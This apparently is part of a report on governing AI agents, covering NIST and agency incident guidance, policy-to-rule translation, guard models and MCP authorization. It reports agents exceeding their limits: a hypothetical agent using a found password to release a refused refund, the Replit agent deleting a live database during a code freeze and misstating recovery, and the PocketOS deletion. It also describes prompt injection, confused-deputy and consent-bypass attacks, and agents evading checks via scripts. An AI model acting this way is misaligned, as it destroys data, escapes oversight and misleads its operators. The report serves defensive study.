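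Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The system should set an agent's permissions independently of what the agent chooses to attempt, and record every action in a log the agent cannot change.

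A tester can check several of these tenets directly, for example by revoking an agent's access mid-task or by tracing a randomly chosen payment to the person who launched the agent. But the tenets depend on each other. To stop a confused deputy, an organisation needs limited permissions, a record of who delegated what, rules kept outside the model, and access decisions that are always the same for the same facts. A company that adopts only the two cheapest of these four may get much less than half the protection.

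Little of this is new in principle. In an earlier post in the series, NIST says many of the challenges have troubled identity systems for decades. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's warning that shared credentials, overly broad access and too many human approvals would bring back old vulnerabilities. The warning about approvals qualifies the cyber agencies' advice to require approval before high-impact actions, because NIST is concerned that people who have to approve everything stop paying attention.

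### When an agent breaks its limits

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate agents. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, though the term normally means AI far beyond human ability. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order told US agencies to use the new term in official communications and non-statutory documents. A search of recent federal guidance for "artificial intelligence" may therefore miss relevant pages.

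The NSA and CISA co-wrote the joint guidance five months before this document appeared, so the National Law Review is wrong to call the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. The document does cover a new subject. Its voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though deployers can use them too.

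The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the intended task or ensure human oversight. The source of a control incident is the AI system itself, rather than somebody attacking a computer system as in an ordinary cyber security incident. Their examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and unauthorised use of physical machinery. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

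"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. Suppose a buyer hides a command in a complaint and the shop's agent obeys it by refunding ten times the price. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads. The refund is not a control incident, because the agent was following an instruction. Suppose instead that nobody interferes, the payment service refuses a refund, and the agent releases the money using an employee's password it found in an old file. This is a control incident, because the agent itself departed from its mandate.

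The distinction is useful because the two cases need different fixes. In the first, the shop needs better protection against hostile messages, while in the second it has to investigate why the agent works around its limits and whether other agents on the same model would too. But the buyer's trick costs the shop just as much, and an investigator may not know at first which kind of case it is. An organisation that counted only control incidents would underestimate how often its agents cause harm, so it also needs the joint guidance, which treats prompt injection as a central risk.

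The first two of the ten practices concern preparation. Developers should build technical controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them, and should prepare their staff with drills, a severity scale and outside auditors. Leaders should accept the risk before a training run starts. The next two practices concern detection. Developers should monitor the agent, the software around it and the network, and should protect the monitors. Agents should have no access to monitoring processes or logs, and staff should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor reading it.

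When something goes wrong, developers should preserve the evidence, including refused tool calls, shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from outside the original model's family. Before restarting, developers should confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

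Replaying an incident is among the most concrete tests in any of the five documents, but a control that stops a past escape can still miss a new one. The practices partly address this weakness by also recommending deliberate attacks on the monitors.

| Document | Written for | Binding? | Specific enough to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Organisations deploying agents | No | Forbidden actions fail when a tester attempts them |
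| Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Governments, critical infrastructure, industry | No | Systems refuse unregistered agents; agents cannot write to logs |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Regulators, standards bodies, industry | No, but sector requirements may follow | Agents stay within the user's authorisation, once it is written down |
| NIST's identity tenets | Deployers, standards bodies | No | Each action traces to one agent and whoever launched it |
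| NIST, NSA and CISA incident practices | Organisations training or evaluating agents | No | New controls catch a replay of the incident |

### How far the coverage gap has closed

None of the four older frameworks contains the shop's basic rule that only an authorised person can release money. The new guidance comes close. The cyber agencies recommend preventing agents from taking high-impact actions without human approval, and IMDA gives payments above a set amount as an example of actions that may need approval. But the shop still decides what counts as high-impact, so it could set its threshold at €10,000, let the agent issue every ordinary refund without approval, and still claim to follow the advice.

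Guidance written for agents gives more attention to gradual change, or drift, than earlier guidance did, and it offers organisations ways to address it. The cyber agencies recommend comparing an agent's current goals with an approved baseline, and IMDA's revision adds advice on managing small changes that have large effects.

The guidance remains weakest on responsibility for other companies' tools and agents. The cyber agencies recommend using only approved tools and versions, and IMDA wants organisations to define responsibilities with their vendors, so responsibility again depends on contracts, as it does under the AI Act. IMDA also acknowledges that outcomes become harder to test and anticipate when agents interact across organisations. If the shop's agent and a courier's agent agree on clearly unreasonable terms, the guidance offers little help in establishing who pays.

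Most of the missing requirements for a single agent inside one organisation now exist in writing, but few organisations have to follow them. Hogan Lovells thinks the joint guidance may become an early security baseline, and the National Law Review expects the incident practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, with effects on contracts, insurance and lawsuits. Lawyers who advise companies have an interest in saying so, but the prediction is plausible because a court deciding whether a company was careless with its agent needs some standard of care, and government guidance is an obvious candidate.

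NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten of its tenets, so even a willing company can't yet do everything on the list. NIST has not yet published its practice guide, which will include example systems built in its laboratory from commercial products.

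## Turning a written requirement into a rule that software can enforce

"Require human approval for high-impact actions" is sensible advice, but a payment system can't execute it until an engineer specifies which actions count, above what amount, who may approve them, and what happens to an order while it awaits approval. Koch proposes a five-step method for working out these details, meant for teams reviewing a design. Koch applies it to one invented purchasing agent and leaves trials on real agents to future research, so the method is untested.

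### Koch's five steps

The team first extracts the objective from the document, for example "ensure access is authorized and auditable". It then rewrites the objective as a list of seven fields, which Koch calls a control tuple. The table shows these fields for two rules from the purchasing example.

| Field | Only approved suppliers receive orders | Purchases above €5,000 need human approval |
|---|---|---|
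| Actor | Purchasing agent | Purchasing agent |
| Action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order |
| Resource | Supplier record | Company money |
| Condition | Supplier is on the approved list | Amount is above €5,000 and nobody has approved it |
| Decision | Allow if true, otherwise deny | Escalate to a person if true, otherwise allow |
| Evidence | Signed record of the check and the order | Approval token, requester's identity, time, unalterable log |
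| Owner | Procurement department | Procurement department |

Writing a requirement as a table row, with fields for the condition, evidence and owner, is useful mostly because it shows what the requirement leaves out. A handbook that requires approval for "large purchases" gives a vague condition and names no evidence or owner. When a team tries to complete the row, it has to ask whether a €5,000 limit includes tax, and whether an employee who requests laptops may also approve the purchase.

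In the third step, the team judges whether software can enforce the rule while the agent is working. Koch gives six criteria. A rule is a good candidate if the harm has to be prevented rather than fixed later, if software can observe the relevant facts before the action, and if the rule is clear-cut. It should also need little social or ethical judgement, guard against mistakes that are hard to undo, and leave clear evidence. Koch calls this scoring, but the criteria have no numbers or weights, so two teams could easily reach different answers.

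Next, the team assigns the rule to one or more layers. Thresholds and exceptions belong with the written objective. Design-time controls limit which tools and data the agent has, runtime controls check its actions, and assurance covers audits and incident reviews. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. Finally, the team checks that the tuple's evidence and owner fields are filled in.

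### The purchasing agent

Koch's agent searches supplier catalogues, retrieves contract data, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends requests for approval. The company has five requirements for it.

The approved-supplier rule is easy to enforce. The company gives the agent a directory containing only approved suppliers, and a runtime check compares the supplier's identification number with that list just before the agent creates an order. The approval threshold is just as easy to enforce, because the tool call includes the order amount and a line of code can compare it with the limit. The runtime check holds any order above €5,000 until a person approves it. The €5,000 limit is Koch's example, and neither ISO nor NIST specifies an amount.

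A third requirement limits the agent to the systems it needs for purchasing. Somebody does most of that work before the agent starts, by deciding what its credentials allow. The fourth requires that people be able to trace and replay every action that changes something. Software has to record the actions as they happen, but people replay and review them afterwards.

The remaining requirement, that supplier ranking should be "fair, explainable, and contestable", is hard to turn into a precise rule. Suppose a new local firm quotes the lowest price for office chairs, and the agent ranks it last because it has no delivery record. Whether that is fair depends on how much the company values a track record and whether it wants to give new suppliers a chance, but the tool call contains neither piece of information.

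A team could replace a fairness requirement with a precise rule, such as one that no supplier may receive more than 40% of orders. Software can enforce that rule, but a ranking that shuts out every new supplier could still satisfy it, and the rule would limit orders to a supplier even when it was the best choice. Koch warns against reducing a broad requirement to a misleading shortcut like this, and assigns fairness to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

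For vague standards, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes pairing a crisp clause with a standard in ordinary language. Software enforces the clause, and a second program, the "semantic evaluator", assesses the same action against the standard. An action that passes the clause but seems to fail the standard can go to a responsible person. The purchasing company could keep its 40% cap and also have a language model look for rankings that seem unfair. This is a design proposal, and it would only help if the model's assessments of fairness were close to the company's.

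Rules as vague as "fair" may be a minority, at least in software work. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,361 rules that 64 popular software projects had written for coding agents. Only 17% concerned reasoning or style that the operating system can't observe, but 74% of the rest lacked details that a check would need. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't identify the command that runs the tests. A language model labelled the rules, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. A corporate ethics policy would probably contain many more vague rules than these projects' instructions do.

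### Two orders of €4,900

Zheng and colleagues also found that 16% of the rules depend on what happened earlier, and that 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. The €5,000 threshold should be a rule of this kind, although it doesn't look like one.

Suppose the purchasing agent orders laptops for €4,900 on Monday and places the same order with the same supplier on Tuesday. As with the shop's four €90 refunds, each order passes the check, and the company has spent €9,800 without anyone's approval. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule, for example when two departments ask for laptops a day apart.

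The fix is to have the check add up all orders to one supplier over 30 days. The second order then brings the total to €9,800 and goes to a person. But the check needs a record of past orders, and someone has to decide how many days to cover and whether two subsidiaries count as one supplier. If a second agent places Tuesday's order, the two agents' checks need to share that record.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, turn this idea into a general framework called "Policies on Paths". A path is the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far on a task. Each policy is a function that the system evaluates before the next step:

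risk = policy(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared records)

The policy returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break it. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce any decision. For the laptops, the policy returns 1 if the 30-day total would exceed €5,000 and nobody has approved it, and 0 otherwise. The shared records include Monday's order even if another agent placed it.

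Kaptein and colleagues use the framework to explain what other controls lack. Ordinary access control checks the agent's identity and the type of action it proposes, but not the path. An agent that may read the customer database and may send email can therefore email the database to a stranger. A prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it doesn't evaluate the path.

With several policies, the system combines the results into one score for the step:

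score = 1 − (1 − risk₁) × (1 − risk₂) × … × (1 − riskₙ)

Three policies that each return 0.1 give a score of about 0.27, which is the probability of breaking at least one of them if the risks are independent. They often aren't, since a spending rule and a rule against split orders react to the same purchase. Ten policies at 0.1 give 0.65, so the system might block an action that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise companies to run new policies in a mode that only logs results before letting them block anything.

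Depending on the score, the system lets the action pass, pauses it for a correction or an approval, or blocks it and ends the task. The company also sets a risk budget, B, for all its agents together. It tries to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping the expected sum of the tasks' final scores at or below B. If 200 tasks are running, each with an expected final score of 0.001, the sum is 0.2. A company with a budget of 0.1 would have to stop some of those tasks or make them safer. The sum uses only the score at each task's last step, so a risky action in the middle isn't counted unless a policy carries its risk forward to the final score.

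The framework hasn't been tested in experiments. Employees of Kyvvu, a company developing such a system, wrote it, and they report that Kyvvu's scores are severity ratings that nobody has calibrated against real violations. A score of 0.7 doesn't yet mean a 70% chance of a violation, so a risk officer couldn't rely on the budget.

The laptop rule doesn't need probabilities, though, and Kaptein and colleagues estimate that most useful policies are similar yes-or-no rules. Engineers have already built such checks. The system in *LEANGUARD* (2026) can block an agent from cancelling a flight if it hasn't looked up the booking first. The calls it stopped in tests included 338 in which an agent tried to change something without the customer's confirmation.

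### Duties and exceptions

Some rules impose duties as well as allowing or forbidding actions. A company may want to ban unapproved suppliers, but allow one in an emergency if the head of procurement agrees, and then require a written report the next day. Deontic logic is the study of permission, prohibition and duty. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents in a prototype called AgenticRei.

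The main example is a bank's payments agent. One rule prohibits the agent from making high-value payments. Another permits them if a treasury officer has approved, and a priority rule lets this permission override the prohibition. The permission comes with a duty to report the payment to the US authorities within 15 days, but a further rule waives this duty for exempt customers. The system refuses anything that no rule permits.

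The threshold for "high-value" is part of the written policy, so raising it leaves a record. Joshi and colleagues want that record because teams often loosen an agent's limits bit by bit, until it has powers that nobody remembers granting.

Software can block a forbidden payment, but it can't guarantee that anyone performs a duty. AgenticRei records the duty and its deadline, and raises an alert if the deadline passes. Programmers can get a similar effect in existing rule engines by chaining separate rules, as Joshi and colleagues concede, so their claim that those engines can't express such policies is too strong. Their approach probably does make such policies easier to read and audit. So far they have measured only its speed, with each decision taking less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary trials, so nobody knows yet whether it reduces violations. The prototype also only simulates the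 check on the approver's credentials.

### Letting a language model do the translation

Writing deontic rules takes someone who understands both governance and formal logic, and few companies employ such a person. An obvious shortcut is to have a language model translate the policy into rules.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) turns written policies for in-car assistants into rules that software can enforce. One policy requires an assistant that turns on the air conditioning to close any window more than 20% open. The rule fetches the window positions, compares each with 20% and produces a command to close each window above that threshold. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the assistant has to close the first two.

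If the system can't validate the details of a command, the rule becomes only advice to the agent. That is reasonable in a car, where an invalid command could be worse than none. In a company, people might not notice that the rule isn't enforced, because it would still appear in the policy file. *VIGIL* (2026) instead has the model mark any rule it can't translate as "Unsupported", which at least gives people a list to work through.

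A mistranslated rule may be worse than a missing one because it seems to work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for two kinds of error: requirements that have no formal rule, and formal rules that no requirement justifies. For the second kind, a "back-translator" describes the rule in ordinary language, working from the formal rule alone, and then compares the description with the original requirement. The comparison should reveal if "above €5,000" had become "above €50,000", but not that the original requirement didn't cover split orders.

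### Replit's code freeze

The easiest option is to put the requirement in the agent's instructions without turning it into a rule that software enforces. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work.

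The instruction was clear, and according to SaaStr's own account, Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze was an objective without a control, so this was an implementation gap. The agent could delete live data because its development work used the same database as the live app, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but that is generated text and poor evidence of a cause.

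In a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and that the company had begun separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses the production database while the editor keeps using the development database, so later development work doesn't directly change live data. Even if an agent in the editor ignores every instruction, the customer records should still be safe.

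This limit is much stronger than the instruction, but also narrower. Lemkin had asked for no changes at all, and separate databases don't stop an agent from rewriting code. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat, though SaaStr doubted that even this would enforce a freeze. To enforce one, the platform would have to remove the agent's ability to write code until a person restored it.

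Other companies have since made the same mistake. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental firms. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave it broad permissions. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, said the coding tool's rules and the company's own project rules had both failed. Crane called these two safeguards, but both were text for the model to follow, so they could easily fail together.

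### What makes agents break stated rules

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how often agents break rules and why, which incidents can't show. Each of 12 language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to recommend a supplier of printer toner. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The uncertified suppliers also delivered faster, and the assistant had instructions to watch costs. The experimenters varied the wording of the rule, the size of the fine and the pressure from colleagues, and ran each combination 25 times.

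When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models complied every time. Adding a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed made several models comply less often. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, although five models stayed at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

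Urgency had the largest effect. With a softer wording of the rule, a small fine and a colleague pressing a deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. When the experimenters added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what users ask, Qwen 3.5 recovered fully, but three models still never complied.

Averaged over all wordings and fines, without added pressure from colleagues, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. This range makes the models look worse than they are, because in a third of the combinations the prompt said the rule was "not mandatory", so choosing an uncertified supplier was not a violation. The softer wording quoted in the paper states only that a regulation exists. The results for direct commands are better evidence of rule-breaking, and compliance with those commands was mostly high unless the prompt included a fine. The models also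 only recommended a supplier in text, and they might behave differently if they could place the order themselves.

An agent's earlier decisions in the same task can also affect whether it follows a rule. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) gave 13 small models queues of ten items to process, such as refunds. The seventh item was forbidden, for example a refund above the approval limit that no manager had approved. Correctly processing a similar but permitted item earlier in the queue could lead a model to process the forbidden one. The task prompt didn't state the rule, so the result may not apply to companies that write their rules down.

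### Whether governance files help

If a short rule in the prompt is unreliable, a company might try a longer one. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, condensed their own governance framework into a procedure of about 5,200 characters and placed it before the agent's task. They tested it on CHI-Bench, 75 simulated healthcare cases that an agent completes through tool calls. In some cases, the agent handles a request for an insurer's permission before treatment.

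On those requests, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 6 of 25 cases without the procedure and 10 with it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3 to 8. But GPT-5.6-sol stayed at 7, and Gemini's average partial-credit score on another type of case fell by about a quarter of the full scale. For Qwen3.6, a smaller model, the procedure reduced successes from 2 to 1 out of 20, while a single sentence telling the agent to check that its changes had been saved raised them to 4.

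With samples this small, the difference between 2 and 4 out of 20 could easily be chance. The result was more convincing when a checklist for each case, based on the insurer's policy and published standards, replaced the general procedure. Opus 4.8 then completed 17 of 25 cases at the first attempt. Governance text seems to help most when it describes what a finished case looks like. The experiment measured whether agents did the job correctly, not whether they stayed within their authority, and Johnson and Naimi left out their framework's enforcement mechanisms, such as human approval.

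### How accurate runtime checks are

Ordinary code is the best check for a precise rule like the €5,000 threshold. But many policies exist only as text, and companies increasingly use a second language model, often called a guard, to compare each proposed tool call with the policy. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's cloud division, tested how well this works. Its main test had 1,070 episodes, half of which contained a call that broke a policy. The policies included spending limits, rules on access to records and a requirement for two approvals.

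| Check | Episodes in which a forbidden call went through | Harmless episodes refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the agent doesn't know the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised guard | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| Phi-4 as guard | 15.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Shang and colleagues' trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |

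Putting the policy in the prompt greatly reduced forbidden calls. The trained guard did better still, but it let through one forbidden call in twelve. The guards judged calls from an agent that hadn't seen the policy, so a company that used both a prompt and a guard might get better results than with either alone.

The false alarms matter more in practice than the table suggests, because real agents rarely break rules in as many as half their tasks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks involve a forbidden call. The trained guard would block about 9 of them, but also about 74 of the 990 harmless tasks, so only about one block in nine would be justified. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a gentler design, in which the check can give the agent feedback and let it try again, and alerts a person only if the retries fail.

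A guard that does well on one kind of violation may do badly on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety filter that Meta released in 2024. It caught 85% of one curated set of violations but only 54% of prompt injections, with a false alarm rate of about 10% in both cases. Meta trained it to recognise harmful content, and a fraudulent payment instruction may contain nothing offensive. Every violation in Shang and colleagues' test can be identified from a single call, so the results don't show whether the guard would notice a violation spread across several calls, such as two orders of €4,900.

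Even an accurate check fails if the action never reaches it. A coding agent can write a script that deletes files and then run it, and a check on tool calls may detect only a request to run a program. Zheng and colleagues therefore place their checks in the operating system, where they can also monitor what the script does. On 361 tasks for personal assistants, this prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, and it added about 2% to the running time of agents' normal work. The checks still have gaps; for instance, a rule that blocks the standard program for saving code changes won't block a substitute the agent has written itself.

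## Identity and permissions

When a runtime check misses a harmful action, the agent's permissions determine whether the action succeeds. If the refund agent's account cannot release money, a hostile message can't trigger a payment from it. The protection depends on whose identity the agent uses, how much access that identity has, when a system checks that access, and whether anyone removes it afterwards.

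### Whose identity the agent uses

A credential is what a program presents to get into a system, such as a password or a long string of characters called a key or token. One of NIST's tenets is that each agent should have its own identity. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* adds that this identity should be tied to the person or system operating the agent. The shop's payment log could then show that the refund agent acted and which employee it acted for.

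Companies can handle much of agent identity and permissions with existing technology. The OAuth standard, for example, lets a calendar app read someone's online calendar without learning their password. The person logs in at an authorization server and approves the access the app requests, and the server issues the app a token for that access. SPIFFE, another standard that NIST recommends, gives identities to programs.

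The quick way to set up an agent is to give it an employee's password or run it inside the employee's account on a laptop. The agent then has all of the employee's access, and the logs don't distinguish its actions from theirs. Some organisations share one token among all employees. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that every action then appears in the log under the same identity, and that replacing the token means updating every employee's configuration. Anyone who finds a fixed key can use it, and NIST warns that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

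### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. A courier company can use MCP to run one "MCP server", a program that offers agents tools such as "book a delivery" and "redirect a parcel", where it might otherwise need a different connector for each brand of agent.

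The application that runs the agent contains an MCP client, which fetches the server's list of tools and passes their names and descriptions to the model. When the model generates a tool call, the client sends it to the server, which carries it out using its own access to the courier's systems.

Each new connection can give an agent abilities that its earlier approval did not cover. Suppose the shop's manager approved the agent when it could only read orders and draft replies, and an engineer then connects the courier's server. The agent can now redirect parcels, which nobody assessed, and send customer data from the order database to another company. Because the model reads the courier's tool descriptions, an outside company can also influence what the agent does.

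The courier's server may also change after the shop approves it. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* explains that the operator of a remote server can change its tool descriptions at any time, without any action by the user. Servers on the user's own machine change only when the user installs an update, but few people check what changed. Under the July 2026 revision, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog calls the largest since launch, clients may store a tool list for a period that the server sets. The shop would need to keep a copy of the list it approved, compare each new list with it, and review the agent again when they differ.

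MCP uses OAuth to control who can call a server. If a client calls a protected server without a token, the server rejects the request and directs the client to an authorization server. Once the user has agreed, the client receives a token and sends it with every request. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server, so a token for the courier's server should not give access to the order database.

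Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current specification, makes authorization optional, as did the previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A server can therefore accept calls from anyone and still comply with the protocol, which is a coverage gap.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% offered their tools without a login, and another 29% relied on fixed keys. The missing logins are less dangerous than the 41% figure implies, because most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 records from a company's internal customer database.

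Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. But they had to exclude 316 servers with strict corporate access controls, so the result is weak evidence about the best-defended companies. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers and found that 380 lacked OAuth, though some of those used keys instead. More alarmingly, it found that a larger pool of 640 servers advertised 687 tools for running commands on the server's computer, with no credential required.

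### How much access the agent gets

OAuth expresses least privilege through scopes, which are named permissions such as "read files". Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting an agent with a few low-risk scopes and adding others when it first needs them. If an agent with read-only access tries to change a file, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The client can then ask the user to approve a new token that includes that scope.

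Other parts of MCP work against this. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a client needs at the start, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The rationale in the guidance is that a general-purpose client can't know which permissions matter, and that the user can decide on the consent screen. This relies on people being careful about granting access, but the user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that excessive permissions persist with agents. The paper proposes addressing this with a model that predicts what a user would allow. The model was right 94.4% of the time when it was confident, but only 66.9% for users with no history of earlier choices.

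Scopes also accumulate. When a client requests an additional scope, it should request all its earlier ones again so that the agent keeps the permissions it needs for other work. This saves the user from repeated prompts. But an agent that needed to change one file on Monday may still be able to change files on Friday, which least privilege is meant to prevent.

A company might grant an agent broad access and count on it to use the narrowest tool that will do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this by giving 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could complete it. To check a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens email and files. Some low-privilege tools failed temporarily,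 with errors such as a lost connection.

Six of the models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent may therefore appear careful in a demonstration where everything works, but use administrator access when the network is unreliable.

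In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), labelling each tool with its privilege level cut premature use of high-privilege tools by half to two-thirds on the larger models. In most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of those tools until the agent had tried the standard ones. The paper concludes that enforcement is still necessary. It is safer to leave out administrator tools that the agent never needs.

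### The check when the agent acts, and the confused deputy

The cyber agencies' joint guidance recommends checking authorisation at every request. In MCP, the server does this by validating the token and then applying rules about what the caller may do. The protocol doesn't supply these rules, so each developer writes them, and many take shortcuts.

In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers, mostly by tracing how their code handles tool calls. They found that 46.4% had missing, cached or reused authorization. In the cached case, a server asks for approval once, stores the result and accepts later calls from any program that can reach it. If an employee approves the shop's agent on Monday, a different program could use that approval on Tuesday without stealing a password. The danger depends on who can reach the server, which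 the 46.4% figure doesn't measure.

A server that checks every call can still check the wrong party's rights, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Suppose a buyer asks a shop's agent, "Where did you deliver order 5512?", but the order belongs to a neighbour. The agent queries the order database, which confirms that the agent's account may read all orders and returns the neighbour's address. The agent then gives the address to the buyer. The database needed to check whether the buyer could read the order.

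The shop could instruct the agent to discuss only the buyer's own orders, but the model might not follow the instruction. A stronger fix is to have the shop's software attach the buyer's identity to every database request and have the database return only that buyer's orders. The identity has to come from the buyer's login, not from the model, because a buyer could get the model to supply someone else's name. MCP doesn't do this automatically and, as Christian Schneider notes, a tool request doesn't inherently identify the user it came from.

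The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance describes another version, in which an attacker bypasses a consent screen. A company runs an MCP server that connects many agents to an outside file-storage service, using a single ID for all of them. When a user first approves access, the storage service saves a cookie in the user's browser so that the user doesn't have to approve it again. An attacker registers a fake client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the storage service detects the cookie and skips the consent screen. The login code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the user's files. To prevent this, the guidance requires such servers to show their own consent page for each new client.

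*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data an agent may reach, from action control, which governs what it may infer and do at the moment it acts. OAuth scopes mostly provide access control. For example, a scope that allows refunds does not determine whether a particular refund is too large.

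### Passing access to another agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, and each should receive less authority than the agent that delegated to it. If the refund agent starts a sub-agent to examine a photograph of the broken lamp, the sub-agent should be able to open that photograph and nothing else.

The shop's identity system can do this by issuing the sub-agent a new, short-lived token with fewer permissions. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and narrow the authorisation at each step.

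The refund agent could more easily hand over its own token, but that would let the sub-agent do everything the refund agent can. MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens meant for other systems or forwarding them, a practice called token passthrough. Forwarded tokens can bypass limits such as request caps, and the next system's log may show the wrong source for an action. But the rule applies only to MCP servers, so it does not stop an agent from copying a key into the instructions it writes for a sub-agent.

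Longer chains of access are harder to protect. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found that 81 connected to other services, so access often passes through several independent organisations before any sub-agent is involved. WorkOS, which sells identity software, reports that NIST treats delegation from one agent to a second and then a third as an open question. A company that builds such chains today has to design much of the protection itself.

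### Removing access

An agent's access should end when its task or project does. Tokens that expire within minutes or hours end most access automatically. For other credentials, the company needs a list of which agents hold them and someone to revoke them.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that agents may keep working long after the user's last involvement, and that the new MCP version therefore documents how clients can request refresh tokens. A refresh token lets a client obtain new access tokens without another login. This is useful for a job that takes three days, but it also means that a short-lived access token doesn't guarantee short-lived access. Broad tokens are also a problem, because when several workflows depend on one token, revoking it stops them all, which gives people a reason not to revoke it.

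A survey by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) and Cequence Security suggests that many companies neglect these steps. EMA questioned 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to the survey release in Global Security Mag, 92% were confident in their governance frameworks, but only 34% of the organisations checked an agent's authority at the moment it attempted a specific action. Most of the others relied on periodic reviews or permissions set at the start.

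Organisations in the survey had also paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. According to the release, many of these pilots left working credentials behind, but it doesn't give a number. Some 65% of respondents reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, though more than half of these cases were near-misses, caught before they did damage.

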